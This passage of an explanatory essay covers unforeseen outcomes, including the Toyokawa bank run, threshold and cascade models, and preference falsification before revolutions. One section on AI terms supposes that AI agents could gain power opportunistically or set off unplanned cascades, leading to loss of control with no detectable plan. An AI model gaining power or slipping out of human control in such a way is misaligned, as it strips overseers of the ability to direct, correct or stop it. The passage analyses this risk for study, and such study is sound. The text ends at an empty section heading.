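# Forecasting outcomes that surprise even the actor who causes them

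## What does it mean for an outcome to surprise the one who causes it?

People and organisations sometimes cause large outcomes that they neither planned nor expected. Sociologists have studied these "unanticipated consequences" since the 1930s, and they also come up in research on bank failures, revolutions and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). One of the best-recorded cases is a run on a Japanese bank in December 1973. The record is good because the police investigated the rumour behind the run as a possible crime and traced it, person by person, to a joke between schoolgirls on a train.

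The bank was the Toyokawa Shinkin Bank in Aichi Prefecture, a sound local cooperative bank, or shinkin. *A Study of the Consistency Between Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Bank Runs* (Arima, Saito and colleagues, 2019) retells the story from a 1974 field study. On 8 December a girl who had just got a job at the bank told two friends about it. They teased her that shinkin banks were dangerous, meaning that robbers might come. She took this to heart and asked a relative that night whether the shinkin was dangerous. The relative assumed she meant Toyokawa and asked another relative, who lived near the bank. That relative told the owner of a beauty salon that the bank seemed to be in trouble. A dry cleaner was present when the salon owner passed this on, and his wife soon knew too. After that, people dropped the "seemed" and said the bank was going under.

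On 13 December a customer used the dry cleaner's telephone to tell his wife to withdraw 1.2 million yen from the bank. He needed the money for business and had not heard the rumour. The cleaner's wife overheard him and concluded that the rumour was true. She and her husband withdrew 1.8 million yen and telephoned about twenty acquaintances. One of them, an amateur radio enthusiast, broadcast the news. That day 59 people withdrew roughly 50 million yen.

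The bank then made things worse. On the 14th it put up a notice inviting anyone with doubts about its management to come upstairs. Depositors decided that the meeting was about winding up the bank, and staff took the notice down at once. To speed up the queue, tellers paid out deposits first and left the interest for later, but customers inferred that the bank could not pay interest. The panic eased only after newspapers had called the rumour false, the Bank of Japan had vouched for the bank, and staff had stacked banknotes a metre high and five metres wide in front of the vault, where customers could see them. Even when the police published how the rumour had spread, some residents insisted that three girls could not have caused the panic and that there must have been a conspiracy.

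Depositors withdrew about 2 billion yen. Nagaoka and Takemura (2009), in *Essential Countermeasures for Bank Runs*, loosely call this sum the bank's losses, though customers were taking out their own money. They report that the Kozakai branch, at the centre of the rumour, had withdrawals of 490 million yen in 1,650 transactions, or about 300,000 yen each. A newspaper headline of 15 December gave totals of 1.4 billion yen and 5,000 people, which fits a count made before the run ended.

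The Toyokawa case helps define some terms. The *actor* is whoever takes the step under discussion, which at Toyokawa could be the teasing friends, the man on the telephone, or the bank with its notice. A *cascade* is a chain in which each step makes further steps by others more likely, as when withdrawals lengthened the queue and the queue brought more withdrawals. The *trigger* is the event that starts a particular cascade, and *fragility* is the condition of a system in which a small trigger can start a large cascade. A *threat model* describes who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. The girls on the train had a threat model in which robbers take the bank's money, but the bank actually faced a queue of its own customers.

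An older Japanese case helps to separate trigger from fragility, which are easy to confuse. In March 1927 the finance minister told a parliamentary committee that the Tokyo Watanabe Bank had failed. It was only close to failing, but the run that followed caused it to fail. More than thirty banks suspended business in March and April. Arima and colleagues regard the minister's slip as merely the trigger and the bank's bad condition as the real cause, so they distinguish the case from Toyokawa, where the bank was healthy. That seems right about the two banks' finances, but there was also fragility in Toyokawa, among the depositors. The oil crisis had already set off panic buying of toilet paper. A finance company in the next town had collapsed seven years before, and the dry cleaner was among its victims. The district also had, in practice, only one bank.

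### Unintended and unforeseen

An outcome can be unintended without surprising the person who causes it, although in everyday speech "unintended" also implies "unforeseen". A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend its side effects but knows about them and accepts them. Governments make similar choices. In 2010 China recorded about 118 boys for every 100 girls at birth. Many writers call this an unintended consequence of the one-child policy, under which families who wanted a son made sure that their only child was a boy. Nobody wanted the imbalance, but according to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, officials expected it, kept it out of public debate and forbade scholars to study it. Calling it unforeseen excuses their decision to accept it.

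The opposite mismatch, intending an outcome without expecting it, is uncommon but not contradictory. A person who buys a lottery ticket intends to win and is astonished if they win.

*Actor surprise* means that the actor whose step set off an outcome did not expect it. The dry cleaner and his wife are an awkward case. They expected the bank to fail, so the crowds at its doors may not have surprised them, but they did not realize that they had helped to gather those crowds. *Observer surprise* means that an outside forecaster did not expect the outcome, whether or not the actor did. Either party can be surprised without the other, so there are four combinations.

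| | The forecaster foresees the outcome | The forecaster does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor foresees it** | A doctor prescribes a drug with well-known side effects. | An army attacks on a day that it has kept secret. |
| **The actor does not** | A carp snaps at a worm, and the angler expects carp for dinner. | Schoolgirls joke about a bank, and a run follows. |

Jörg Friedrichs gives the example of a carp that knows it wants the worm but knows nothing about anglers. He uses it to argue that what looks like unpredictability is often a failure to see the wider picture.

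People are in the carp's position whenever the result of an act depends on how others respond. The man at the dry cleaner's knew exactly why he wanted 1.2 million yen. But the result of his call depended on what the woman behind the counter had heard that week and on what her family had lost seven years earlier, and he could not have worked out either from his own intentions. People also differ in their *thresholds*, the number of others who must act before they act too, and an actor has no special knowledge of other people's thresholds. A forecaster with a survey of depositors, or with a list of earlier runs and the conditions before them, might know more. Such a forecaster would probably predict that a run on some small bank was more likely than usual that winter, but not which bank or how the run would start.

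John Locke made a forecast of this sort in the 1690s, when the English parliament was considering a lower legal limit on interest. The limit was meant to help borrowers, but according to Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, Locke argued that it would hurt them, because lenders would find ways round the law and borrowers would bear the cost, while lenders who obeyed would lend less. Locke needed a model of lenders to make this forecast, but he didn't need to know the legislators' minds better than they did.

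The actor has the advantage over the forecaster when the outcome depends mostly on the actor's own plan, as with the army and its secret date. So compared with the actor, a forecaster should do well on outcomes that result from other people's reactions and badly on conspiracies.

Often both are wrong, as Arima and colleagues found in their own laboratory. Between August 2016 and July 2017, they ran eight sessions in which students at Kansai University played depositors. At first, students who wanted to withdraw clicked a button while the others waited, and the banks failed more often than theory predicted. The team thinks this was probably because the students could hear the clicks and took each one as a sign that somebody had withdrawn. When the team added a second button for leaving the money in, so that everybody clicked, the banks became very stable. If so, students who meant only to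 take out their money had also alarmed the others, through a signal the researchers didn't realize they had created.

### Merton's five sources

In his 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the first full analysis of why actors fail to foresee what they cause, and he named five reasons.

The two most common causes are ignorance and error. People act in ignorance often because they cannot wait or because finding out more would take too many resources. Error covers mistakes in judging the situation or in choosing and carrying out an action. Merton thought these mistakes often came from habit, when people repeat what worked before without checking that circumstances are still the same. The notice at Toyokawa looks like an error of this kind, since asking a worried customer upstairs for a talk is good manners on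 an ordinary day.

Merton called the third source the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which the actor wants the immediate result so badly that he does not consider the further ones. Friedrichs makes a similar point about his carp. If it had a little reason, it could predict the hook but would still be tempted to bite.

The fourth source is basic values. People sometimes do what their values require and treat the consequences as irrelevant. Merton took his example from Max Weber. Protestants who worked hard and spent little as a religious duty accumulated wealth, and that wealth weakened the austerity that had produced it. The fifth source is prediction itself. A public forecast changes what people do, which can make the forecast false. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, and workers organised partly in response, which helped make the prediction false.

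Later writers do not always divide the list the same way. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, refers to five sources but lists six, with complexity separate from ignorance.

How to prevent such outcomes depends on their source. Better information can correct ignorance and many errors. It helps much less when an actor is driven by an interest or a value, because the actor may have the information and not consult it. With the fifth source, the forecaster's own statement affects the outcome. The finance minister of 1927 thought he was reporting a bank failure, but his statement helped to bring it about, which is the opposite of the effect Marx's forecast had.

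### Three ways of gaining power

Power is one thing people can acquire without foreseeing it. An actor may gain power without seeking it, seek it without a plan, or gain it through a plan. Which of these applies depends on whether the actor wanted the power before having it and whether they chose the steps in advance.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe a case of the first kind in their book *Underground Empire*. Much of the world's internet traffic and finance passes through networks centred on the United States, which also has a disproportionate share of the world's data centres. This gives the American government power over other countries that, according to *Weaponized Plumbing*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, came about "largely by happenstance". Private companies built most of the networks for profit, and officials discovered their uses later, especially after the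 attacks of September 2001. "Happenstance" may be slightly too strong, because, as Inside Story notes, the new networks followed older lines of economic and political power, so their centre was always more likely to be in America than in a less powerful country such as Portugal.

Aiming at power without a plan leads to what may be called *opportunistic influence*, which is power or access that an actor takes as chances arise. The standard example is Cosimo de' Medici, the banker who took control of Florence in 1434 and founded a dynasty that dominated the city for three centuries. Machiavelli, writing almost a century later, attributed Cosimo's success to deep and ruthless scheming. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, disagree. They reconstructed the marriages, loans, business partnerships and other ties among the leading families, and concluded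 that Cosimo had no "grand design" to take over the state. A political party first formed around him out of those ties, and he suddenly grasped what it could do only during the war with Milan. Afterwards he rarely made a speech, held the city's highest office for just three two-month terms, and mostly responded to requests, which tended to serve his interests. Padgett and Ansell call his manner "flexible opportunism", meaning that he kept his options open while others committed themselves.

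Cosimo's career therefore starts in the first category and moves into the second. How firmly it belongs in the second depends on what he privately wanted, and there is less evidence about that than about who married whom. Network data can show that the party existed before anyone used it as a party, but not what Cosimo intended. Vespasiano da Bisticci, who knew him, wrote that whenever Cosimo wanted something he contrived to make it look like another man's idea. This describes a man who had aims and hid them well, and such a man can leave records very similar to those of a man with no plan.

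The third way is by a plan. Officers who plot a coup choose the date, the barracks and the broadcasting station beforehand. They may be delighted if they win, but the attempt surprises only other people. An opportunist is somewhere in between, glad to have power in general but often surprised by the form it takes.

### The terms for AI

An *AI model* is a program that developers train on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to complete a task over many steps. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. A company can run thousands of instances at once, and because they are copies, they tend to react similarly to the same message, while a crowd of depositors might not.

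*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. It need not involve malice or a plan. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists loss of control among AI's risks. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, from the news site heise online, scientists see particular danger in systems that act on their own, because it is harder for people to step in and limit the damage.

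In most AI threat models, a system foresees its own rise to power and plans it, so people who use these models look for signs of a plan. If agents can also set off cascades they did not expect, or gain power as opportunities arise, a developer could search every instance, find no plan, and still lose control.

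## How can a small act have a large result that nobody planned?

The run at Toyokawa grew because each person who reacted gave others a reason to react. Sociologists, economists and epidemiologists have built simple models of such chains. In these models, a single ordinary act can affect a whole population or nobody, depending mostly on the people around the actor.

### A hundred people in a square

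*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person joins once the number of rioters reaches their threshold, the point where the benefits of joining, as that person sees them, begin to exceed the costs. The risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so more cautious people have higher thresholds. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 will riot alone, and breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

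If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by somebody whose threshold is 2, the window still gets broken, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one person. Granovetter suggests that newspapers would report the first event as a crowd of radicals rioting, and the second as a demented troublemaker breaking a window while solid citizens looked on. Yet the two crowds are identical except that one person's threshold is higher by one.

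The people who act in each round are those whose thresholds are at or below the share acting in the previous round. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below x, and r(t) is the share acting in round t, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). Starting from zero and applying this rule until the share stops changing gives the outcome. In the original crowd, F(0) is 1%, F(1%) is 2%, F(2%) is 3%, and so on up to 100%. In the altered crowd, F(0) and F(1%) are both 1%, so the process stops at 1%.

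The crowd settles where F(r) = r. On a graph with a diagonal line marking where the two axes are equal, this is the first point where the curve of F crosses the diagonal from above. There may be other resting points further up that the crowd can't reach by itself. The altered crowd has one at 100, and everybody would have joined if a stranger had broken a second window.

An even spread of thresholds is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average threshold of 25. He then varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around that average. As the spread widens, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100, because the curve no longer touches the diagonal at the low end. An observer would have little warning of this jump. After twelve rounds,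 about five people are rioting with a standard deviation of 12.2, and nearly six with 12.3. In the first case the number levels off before it reaches six, while in the second everyone eventually riots.

### The reproduction number

Granovetter's rioters decide whether to join by how many others already have. In many other chains one contact is enough, as when a person catches a disease from one carrier or repeats a rumour after hearing it once. The usual measure of how such a chain spreads is the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of further cases that one case directly causes. The dry cleaner and his wife at Toyokawa telephoned about twenty acquaintances. If, on average, one in twenty of the people called had then telephoned twenty others, R would have been 1.

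When R is below 1, the first case causes R further cases on average, those cause R² more, and so on. The expected total is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1−R), which is 2 cases at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. A change in R from 0.9 to 0.99 would be very hard to notice from inside the chain, but it makes the expected total ten times larger.

Most chains are far shorter than the average. Suppose R is 0.99 and the number of further cases each case causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events. Then 37% of chains end with the first case, and a few very long chains raise the average to 100 cases. Someone who had started a dozen such chains and seen them all end early might reasonably but wrongly think that the thirteenth was safe.

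When R is above 1, the sum grows without limit and the formula no longer applies. But a chain may still die out, because R is only an average and the first few cases may happen to cause no others. For example, if each case causes two more with probability ¾ and none with probability ¼, R is 1.5. Let q be the chance that the chain dies out. This happens if the first case causes no others, with probability ¼, or if it causes two and both of their chains die out, with probability ¾q². So q = ¼ + ¾q², which has the solutions ⅓ and 1. The right solution is ⅓, because the chance that the chain has ended is 0.25 after the first case, 0.30 after one more generation and 0.32 after another, and it approaches ⅓ without passing it. The chain therefore has a two in three chance of continuing, and in practice it then grows until it runs short of new people to reach.

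With a Poisson distribution, the chance S that the chain never dies out satisfies S = 1 − e^(−RS). One way to solve this is to put a positive guess for S into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat until the number stops changing. S is about 18% for R = 1.1, 58% for R = 1.5 and 80% for R = 2.

These percentages depend on how evenly people pass the thing on. If one case in ten causes twenty others and the rest cause none, R is still 2, but the chance that the chain survives drops from 80% to about 8%. A rumour in a town with one amateur radio operator might behave a little like this, because it will probably die out unless it reaches him.

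### The people one neighbour can tip

Granovetter's basic model assumes that everybody sees the whole crowd. He knew this was unrealistic and ran simulations in which people gave more weight to friends than to strangers. The result for the altered crowd hardly changed, rarely going beyond five to ten rioters. The original crowd, which had produced 100 rioters, now most often produced one.

In the sociologist Duncan Watts's model, published in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), each person watches only a few others, called neighbours, and acts once the fraction of them who have acted reaches that person's threshold. At the start only one person has acted, so the cascade depends on people whom a single neighbour can prompt to act. Someone with k neighbours, one of whom has acted, will follow only if their threshold is 1/k or less. With a threshold of 0.18, a person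 with five neighbours follows because 1/5 is 0.20, but a person with six doesn't because 1/6 is about 0.17.

A large cascade can happen only if the people whom one neighbour can tip are connected to one another across the network. This condition works like a reproduction number. When someone acts, a neighbour with k links who can be tipped also acts and exposes k−1 others, while a neighbour who can't be tipped exposes nobody. The average number of people each neighbour exposes must be more than 1.

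For a network with random links, where everyone's threshold is 0.18, Watts's formula gives these averages:

| Average number of neighbours | People exposed per link followed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.3 |

Large cascades happen only when people have a moderate number of neighbours, a range Watts calls the cascade window. Below this range, there are too few links for a cascade to spread far, and above it, one active neighbour is too small a share of a person's neighbours to prompt that person to act. The limits in his simulations differed slightly from the formula's because the formula assumes an infinitely large network.

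Near the upper limit, the network looks safe. In one set of 1,000 trials, Watts found a single cascade that swept through almost the whole network, while the others stayed tiny. He called the act that started it "a priori indistinguishable" from the rest. The cascade grew so large because the same links that had blocked the other 999 helped it spread once it was under way. After enough people have acted, those who would have ignored one active neighbour have several, so they act too.

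People who want to start or prevent cascades often look for the best-connected person. This makes sense near the lower limit of the window, where the best-connected people are much more likely than others to set off a large cascade. Near the upper limit, where cascades are bigger, the trigger is more likely to be someone with an average number of neighbours, because there are more people like that.

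### Copying others for good reasons

In the models so far, people follow others by assumption. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows why a sensible person might do so even against their own evidence.

In one example, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each has a private hint that is right, say, 75% of the time. Each can also see what earlier people chose, but not their hints. The first person follows their own hint. The second also follows their own hint if it agrees with the first person's choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, so the second person tosses a coin.

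Suppose people decide in turn whether to adopt something, and each has a private hint about its value and can see the earlier choices. If the first two adopt, the third should adopt even if their own hint is unfavourable, because the first adoption certainly came from a favourable hint and the second probably did. The third person's choice therefore reveals nothing about their hint. The fourth learns no more from earlier choices than the third did and copies too, as does everyone after. Bikhchandani and his co-authors call this an *informational cascade*. The term is narrower than "cascade" because it applies only once people have stopped using their own information.

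Copying of this kind starts quickly. Even if the hints are hardly better than coin tosses, the chance that an informational cascade has begun after ten people is more than 99.9%. With hints that are right 75% of the time, a thousand people who watch one another settle on the right choice about 81% of the time, barely better than one person alone. If they pooled their hints instead, they would almost never be wrong.

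This conformity is easy to break because it may rest on only one or two hints. A public announcement can make people consult their own evidence again, even if it is less informative than a single private hint. If announcements as informative as one private hint come an average of ten times per thousand people, the share of correct outcomes rises from 81% to 98%.

Bikhchandani and colleagues offer a possible example from a New Mexico village with 84 maize growers. None grew a new hybrid in 1945. By 1947, 60% did, since it yielded three times as much, but by 1949 only 3% did, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. This is not a very clear example, because families who had eaten the maize for two winters had much more than a small hint to go on, and the early growers may simply have believed the yield figures.

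In the model, people act on hints about the same question everyone else is trying to answer, so others can at least interpret an early choice correctly. At Toyokawa, the withdrawal that alarmed the dry cleaner's wife contained no hint about the bank, so people could not interpret it correctly.

### What the actor would have to know

The person who breaks the window throws the same stone for the same reason in both of Granovetter's crowds. To foresee the result, this person would have to know whether anybody in the crowd has a threshold of exactly 1. The average threshold doesn't help, since it is 49.5 in one crowd and 49.51 in the other. In Watts's network, the actor would need to know how many people the actor's neighbours watch, and how many those neighbours' own neighbours watch. In an informational cascade, the actor would need to know what people who decide later think the earlier ones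 have seen.

Because so much depends on other people, the size of the trigger is a poor guide to the size of the outcome. One person starts every chain described above, and the results range from one case to the whole population. The trigger's size can still matter. Two broken windows would have set off the altered crowd where one did not, and when R is below 1, twice as many first cases lead on average to twice as many in total. But an actor who assumes that a small act can only have a small result is relying on a rule that fails when the system is near a critical point, and hardly anyone inside the system can tell whether it is.

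A forecaster who only wants to know how often large outcomes occur needs less information. Granovetter imagines a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and draws crowds of 100 from it at random. In 37% of these crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0%, so nothing happens. In another 14%, one person breaks a window but nobody has a threshold of 1%, so nobody joins in. More than half of the crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, though they come from the same city with the same grievances.

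In another of his examples, any gathering has a 10% chance of turning into a large riot. A town with one gathering a year will probably have no large riot, while a city with ten has a 65% chance of at least one. We can make this forecast without knowing anything about the people at any particular gathering, though we would need measurements to tell whether real cascades can be forecast even this well.

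Real people are also less exact than the ones in these models, and their small random errors may make a group's behavior easier to forecast. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) repeated Granovetter's bell-curve example with a standard deviation of 12.2, but let people make occasional mistakes, such as joining slightly too early. Without mistakes, a quarter of the randomly drawn crowds ended with nearly everybody taking part, and the others failed. With mistakes, all crowds of 100 reached full participation, usually within 25 rounds. Mistakes did not have this effect in groups of ten, which had too few people for somebody to make a useful mistake at the right moment.

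The result weakens Granovetter's most famous example. Macy and Evtushenko describe the errors as small, and they average about 3%, but they are concentrated near each person's threshold. By their formula, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has about a 45% chance of joining in any given round, so a one-person gap in the thresholds would seldom stop the crowd for long. Errors also sometimes started cascades in crowds that otherwise had too few low-threshold people to start one. In those cases, a forecaster who had checked for instigators and found none would have been wrongly confident that no riot would start.

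### Can anybody observe a threshold?

These models became a popular explanation of the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread from Tunisia across the Arab world from late 2010. The writer Tom Slee thought people expected too much of them. In *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, Slee (2012) objects in particular to theories in which citizens hide their real views until enough others speak up. He argues that before an uprising, citizens who are hiding their discontent look just like contented ones, so observers can tell which they were only afterwards.

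The same complaint applies to thresholds. If a crowd riots, the modeller can infer that the thresholds had no gaps, and if it doesn't, that there was a gap. A theory that fits either result so easily has not explained much. Slee adds that modellers put networks into their models at the start, so they can't claim to have discovered that networks matter. He also doubts that there is safety in numbers, which is Granovetter's reason why people become more willing to riot as the crowd grows. Slee points out that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there.

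Granovetter had already accepted part of this. He wrote that thresholds are hard to measure with confidence before people act, and suggested inferring them from the order in which people adopt something new. A researcher could then relate those thresholds to traits such as age and education, and use the relationship to predict what will happen elsewhere.

In 1977, David Dozier tried to use thresholds to predict outcomes, with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He estimated the relationship between the women's characteristics and their thresholds in 18 villages, then predicted the outcome in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, his predictions were much better, and many were almost perfectly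 accurate. Granovetter reports that some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period Dozier was predicting. The test therefore shows that thresholds can be useful when they are known well, but not that anyone could have known them in time.

Later evidence is mixed. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports that a threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a laboratory society would abandon an old norm as people's preferences gradually changed. But the experimenters controlled much of what determines a threshold, which nobody does in a public square.

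School records from Chile's 2011 student protests provide evidence closer to ordinary life. *Collective Action in Networks* (González, 2018) found that students skipped school on a protest day only when more than 40% of their network did. Slee had found this kind of observation missing, although this one was also made after the event.

A field experiment in Hong Kong found the opposite of what threshold models predict. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked more than 1,200 university students whether they planned to join the annual march on 1 July, and how many of their fellow students they thought would go. The day before the march, the researchers told some of them the true number who planned to attend. Students who had guessed too low now expected a bigger march and were less likely to go, while those who had guessed too high expected a smaller one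 and were more likely to go. If people behave like this, each new marcher slightly discourages the next, which weakens the chain reaction. Cantoni and his co-authors think this may be because the march belonged to a long-running movement in a place that still protected basic rights of protest. They expect people may follow one another more in a single confrontation that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat. That is plausible, but it means a forecaster has to establish whether people follow or avoid a crowd before estimating the exact distribution of thresholds.

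Some modellers have tried to derive thresholds instead of assuming them. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping* shows that a broad spread of thresholds emerges when people become active through contact with others in a network. This answers the objection that the spread is arbitrary, but the network is still an assumption, so Slee's second objection still applies.

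Slee himself supplied perhaps the best defence of the general idea. *Notes on Identity, Institutions, and Uprisings* (2013) accepts that any model with more than one resting point can produce cascades, and builds one that needs no hidden opinions. Protest makes it matter more which side a person is on, so people who had been mildly content have to choose, and some change sides. Slee quotes a Marxist who was astonished by Paris in 1968, when the students building barricades "were not even political". On this account, even an honest survey of private opinions would not have predicted the revolt, because the opinions did not yet exist. A forecaster would have needed to know how strongly each new barricade would push onlookers to take a side.

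## Why did revolutions surprise the people who made them and gained from them?

If the onlookers in Paris in 1968 formed their opinions only after the barricades went up, no survey could have found those opinions beforehand. The economist Timur Kuran instead argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that many people who join a revolution have disliked the government for years and kept quiet about it. They hide their views from one another as well as from the police, so nobody, including the people about to bring the government down, knows how weak it is.

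### Private opinions and public loyalty

Kuran calls the position a person would take in a secret ballot their *private preference*, and the position they take in front of others their *public preference*. Pretending to hold a view because of social pressure is *preference falsification*. The Czech playwright Václav Havel described an example in his 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless*. A greengrocer puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among his onions and carrots. He doesn't feel strongly about the slogan, but he could get into trouble for not displaying it. His customers, who have slogans of their own to display, see another shop that appears loyal.

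In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference x between 0, full agreement with the government, and 1, full agreement with the opposition. Everyone publicly backs one side and gets two kinds of satisfaction from doing so, reputation and integrity. Reputation is the company, protection and other rewards that a side can offer, which increase with the number of its supporters. Integrity increases as the person's public position gets closer to x. If everyone expects a share S of people to back the opposition, a person gets F(S) + N(x) from joining the opposition and f(1−S) + N(1−x) from staying with the government, where F and f stand for reputation and N for integrity. The person changes sides when the first sum becomes larger.

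As S rises, F(S) rises and f(1−S) falls, so each person has a threshold at which they switch sides. Those who privately hate the government switch early, and its sincere supporters switch late or never. In Iran, some of the Shah's supporters stayed loyal at great risk even after he had gone. The model leaves out what a person might gain from living under a new government, because one person's choice has almost no effect on whether the government falls. But Kuran gives a lieutenant in the capital more weight than a peasant in a remote district, so a small but influential minority can carry out a revolution.

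Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), a paper on the fall of communism in eastern Europe, gives a simplified example with ten people. Each person joins the open opposition once it reaches a certain percentage of the population, and their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. At first only the first person joins, so the opposition stays at 10%. Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter at a government ministry, and her threshold drops from 20 to 10. She joins, which brings in the third person, then the fourth, and so on until 90% are in opposition. If the third person's threshold had been 30, the opposition would have stopped at two people.

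The arithmetic comes from Granovetter, and Kuran adds a reason why nobody can do it in advance. Before the visit to the ministry, nine of the ten people look equally loyal. The woman who starts the revolution doesn't know that the third person is waiting for someone like her, because the third person has good reason to keep quiet about it.

Kuran also proposed a measure, *revolutionary potential*, of how near a society is to such an upheaval. It is the share of people a revolution would bring over to the opposition, minus the rise in expected opposition needed to start it. He calculated it for several imaginary societies. In the four below, nobody opposes the government in public.

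| Condition of the society | Expected opposition needed to start a revolution | Opposition after a revolution | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private opinion and rewards favour the government | No level is enough | None occurs | 0 |
| Private opinion has moved against the government | Over 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| Supporting the opposition has also become more rewarding | Over 20% | 100% | 0.8 |
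| Private opinion has moved further still | Over 15% | 100% | 0.85 |

In the last society, a fifth of the people privately agree completely with the opposition, yet no more people protest than in the first. Discontent can make a revolution possible, but in this model it cannot start one without a change in what people expect others to do or in what they risk by speaking out.

Governments sometimes make that change themselves. In the late 1970s the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, partly to avoid seeming to give in to President Jimmy Carter, who was campaigning for human rights. These measures were popular, but they also let Iranians find out how many others were dissatisfied. Alexis de Tocqueville had noticed the same thing about prerevolutionary France, and concluded that a bad government is in most danger when it starts to reform.

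A government that punishes critics therefore destroys information it needs. It can commission secret polls, but it may not want anyone to see them. In communist Czechoslovakia, every issue of the official bulletin on public opinion warned researchers not to show it even to their friends. Opponents had even less information, since they could count only the people who had already spoken up, and the people around a known dissident don't represent the country well.

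### Who was surprised?

Kuran's evidence that revolutions surprise people is strongest for rulers, who had the most to lose by being wrong. Tocqueville concluded from documents written before 1789 that Louis XVI regarded the middle class as his firmest support, but the middle class then led the revolt against him. In Petrograd in 1917, two days before the Russian monarchy fell, the Tsarina dismissed the general strike as the work of hooligans who would stay at home if the weather were colder. In May 1978, the Empress of Iran asked who Khomeini was. Eight months later, the movement led by Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, an exiled cleric, had driven her husband out of the country.

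Foreign observers also failed to foresee these revolutions. Three days before the Tsar's overthrow, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious". The CIA judged the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he left Iran.

The revolutionaries were wrong too, which is more surprising. In January 1917, Lenin told young socialists in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The Tsar abdicated less than eight weeks later. Kuran paraphrases the remark as a flat prediction that older men would not live to see the revolution, and he repeats this version in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. But Lenin said "may", and in the same lecture he predicted that the war would bring popular uprisings in Europe in the coming years. He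 expected a revolution but did not know that one was so close.

Voltaire was in much the same position in 1764, when he wrote to a friend that a revolution was certain to come and that he would not have the pleasure of seeing it. Kuran therefore goes too far when he tells Mounk that there is "not a shred of evidence" that anyone foresaw 1789. But neither Voltaire nor Lenin knew when the revolution would come, and they would have needed to know that to prepare for it.

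Khomeini is a clearer case. In public he insisted that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. He was falsifying in the opposite direction from the greengrocer, by showing more confidence than he had. This was useful because, in Kuran's model, people act on how much opposition they expect.

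The evidence for 1989 includes a survey as well as anecdotes. In January of that year, the East German leader Erich Honecker said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in fifty or a hundred years if the reasons for it remained. *The Fall of the Berlin Wall* (FPRI, 2013) traces his confidence partly to the respectful reception he had received in West Germany in 1987. Most East Germans also began the year without hope, according to *Das letzte Jahr der DDR* (Kowalczuk, Segert and colleagues, 2019). In a West German poll from 1989 (German History in Documents and Images), 23% thought that a united Germany would definitely or probably emerge in the foreseeable future, 33% thought it would not, and 44% were unsure. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2016), the historian Harold James ended a book published that year by predicting that the two Germanys would probably stay apart,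 which he was able to correct in the paperback.

Between 17 February and 15 March 1990, at Kuran's request, the Allensbach Institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, another 18% said yes, but not so fast, and 76% said it had completely surprised them.

Faulty memory probably lowered these figures, because the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in experiments that people who know how something turned out overestimate how well they had foreseen it. The word "peaceful" in the question is a bigger problem, because somebody who had expected a violent revolution could truthfully have answered that this one was a complete surprise. The Chinese army had killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and many people in Leipzig feared the same when about 70,000 marched there on 9 October.

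Protesters may also have differed from bystanders. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp concludes from other surveys made in 1990 that East German protesters overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, the first protesters were more hopeful than the evidence justified, as well as braver than their neighbours, and their hope helped produce the protests that persuaded others the regime could be changed.

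### The evening of 9 November

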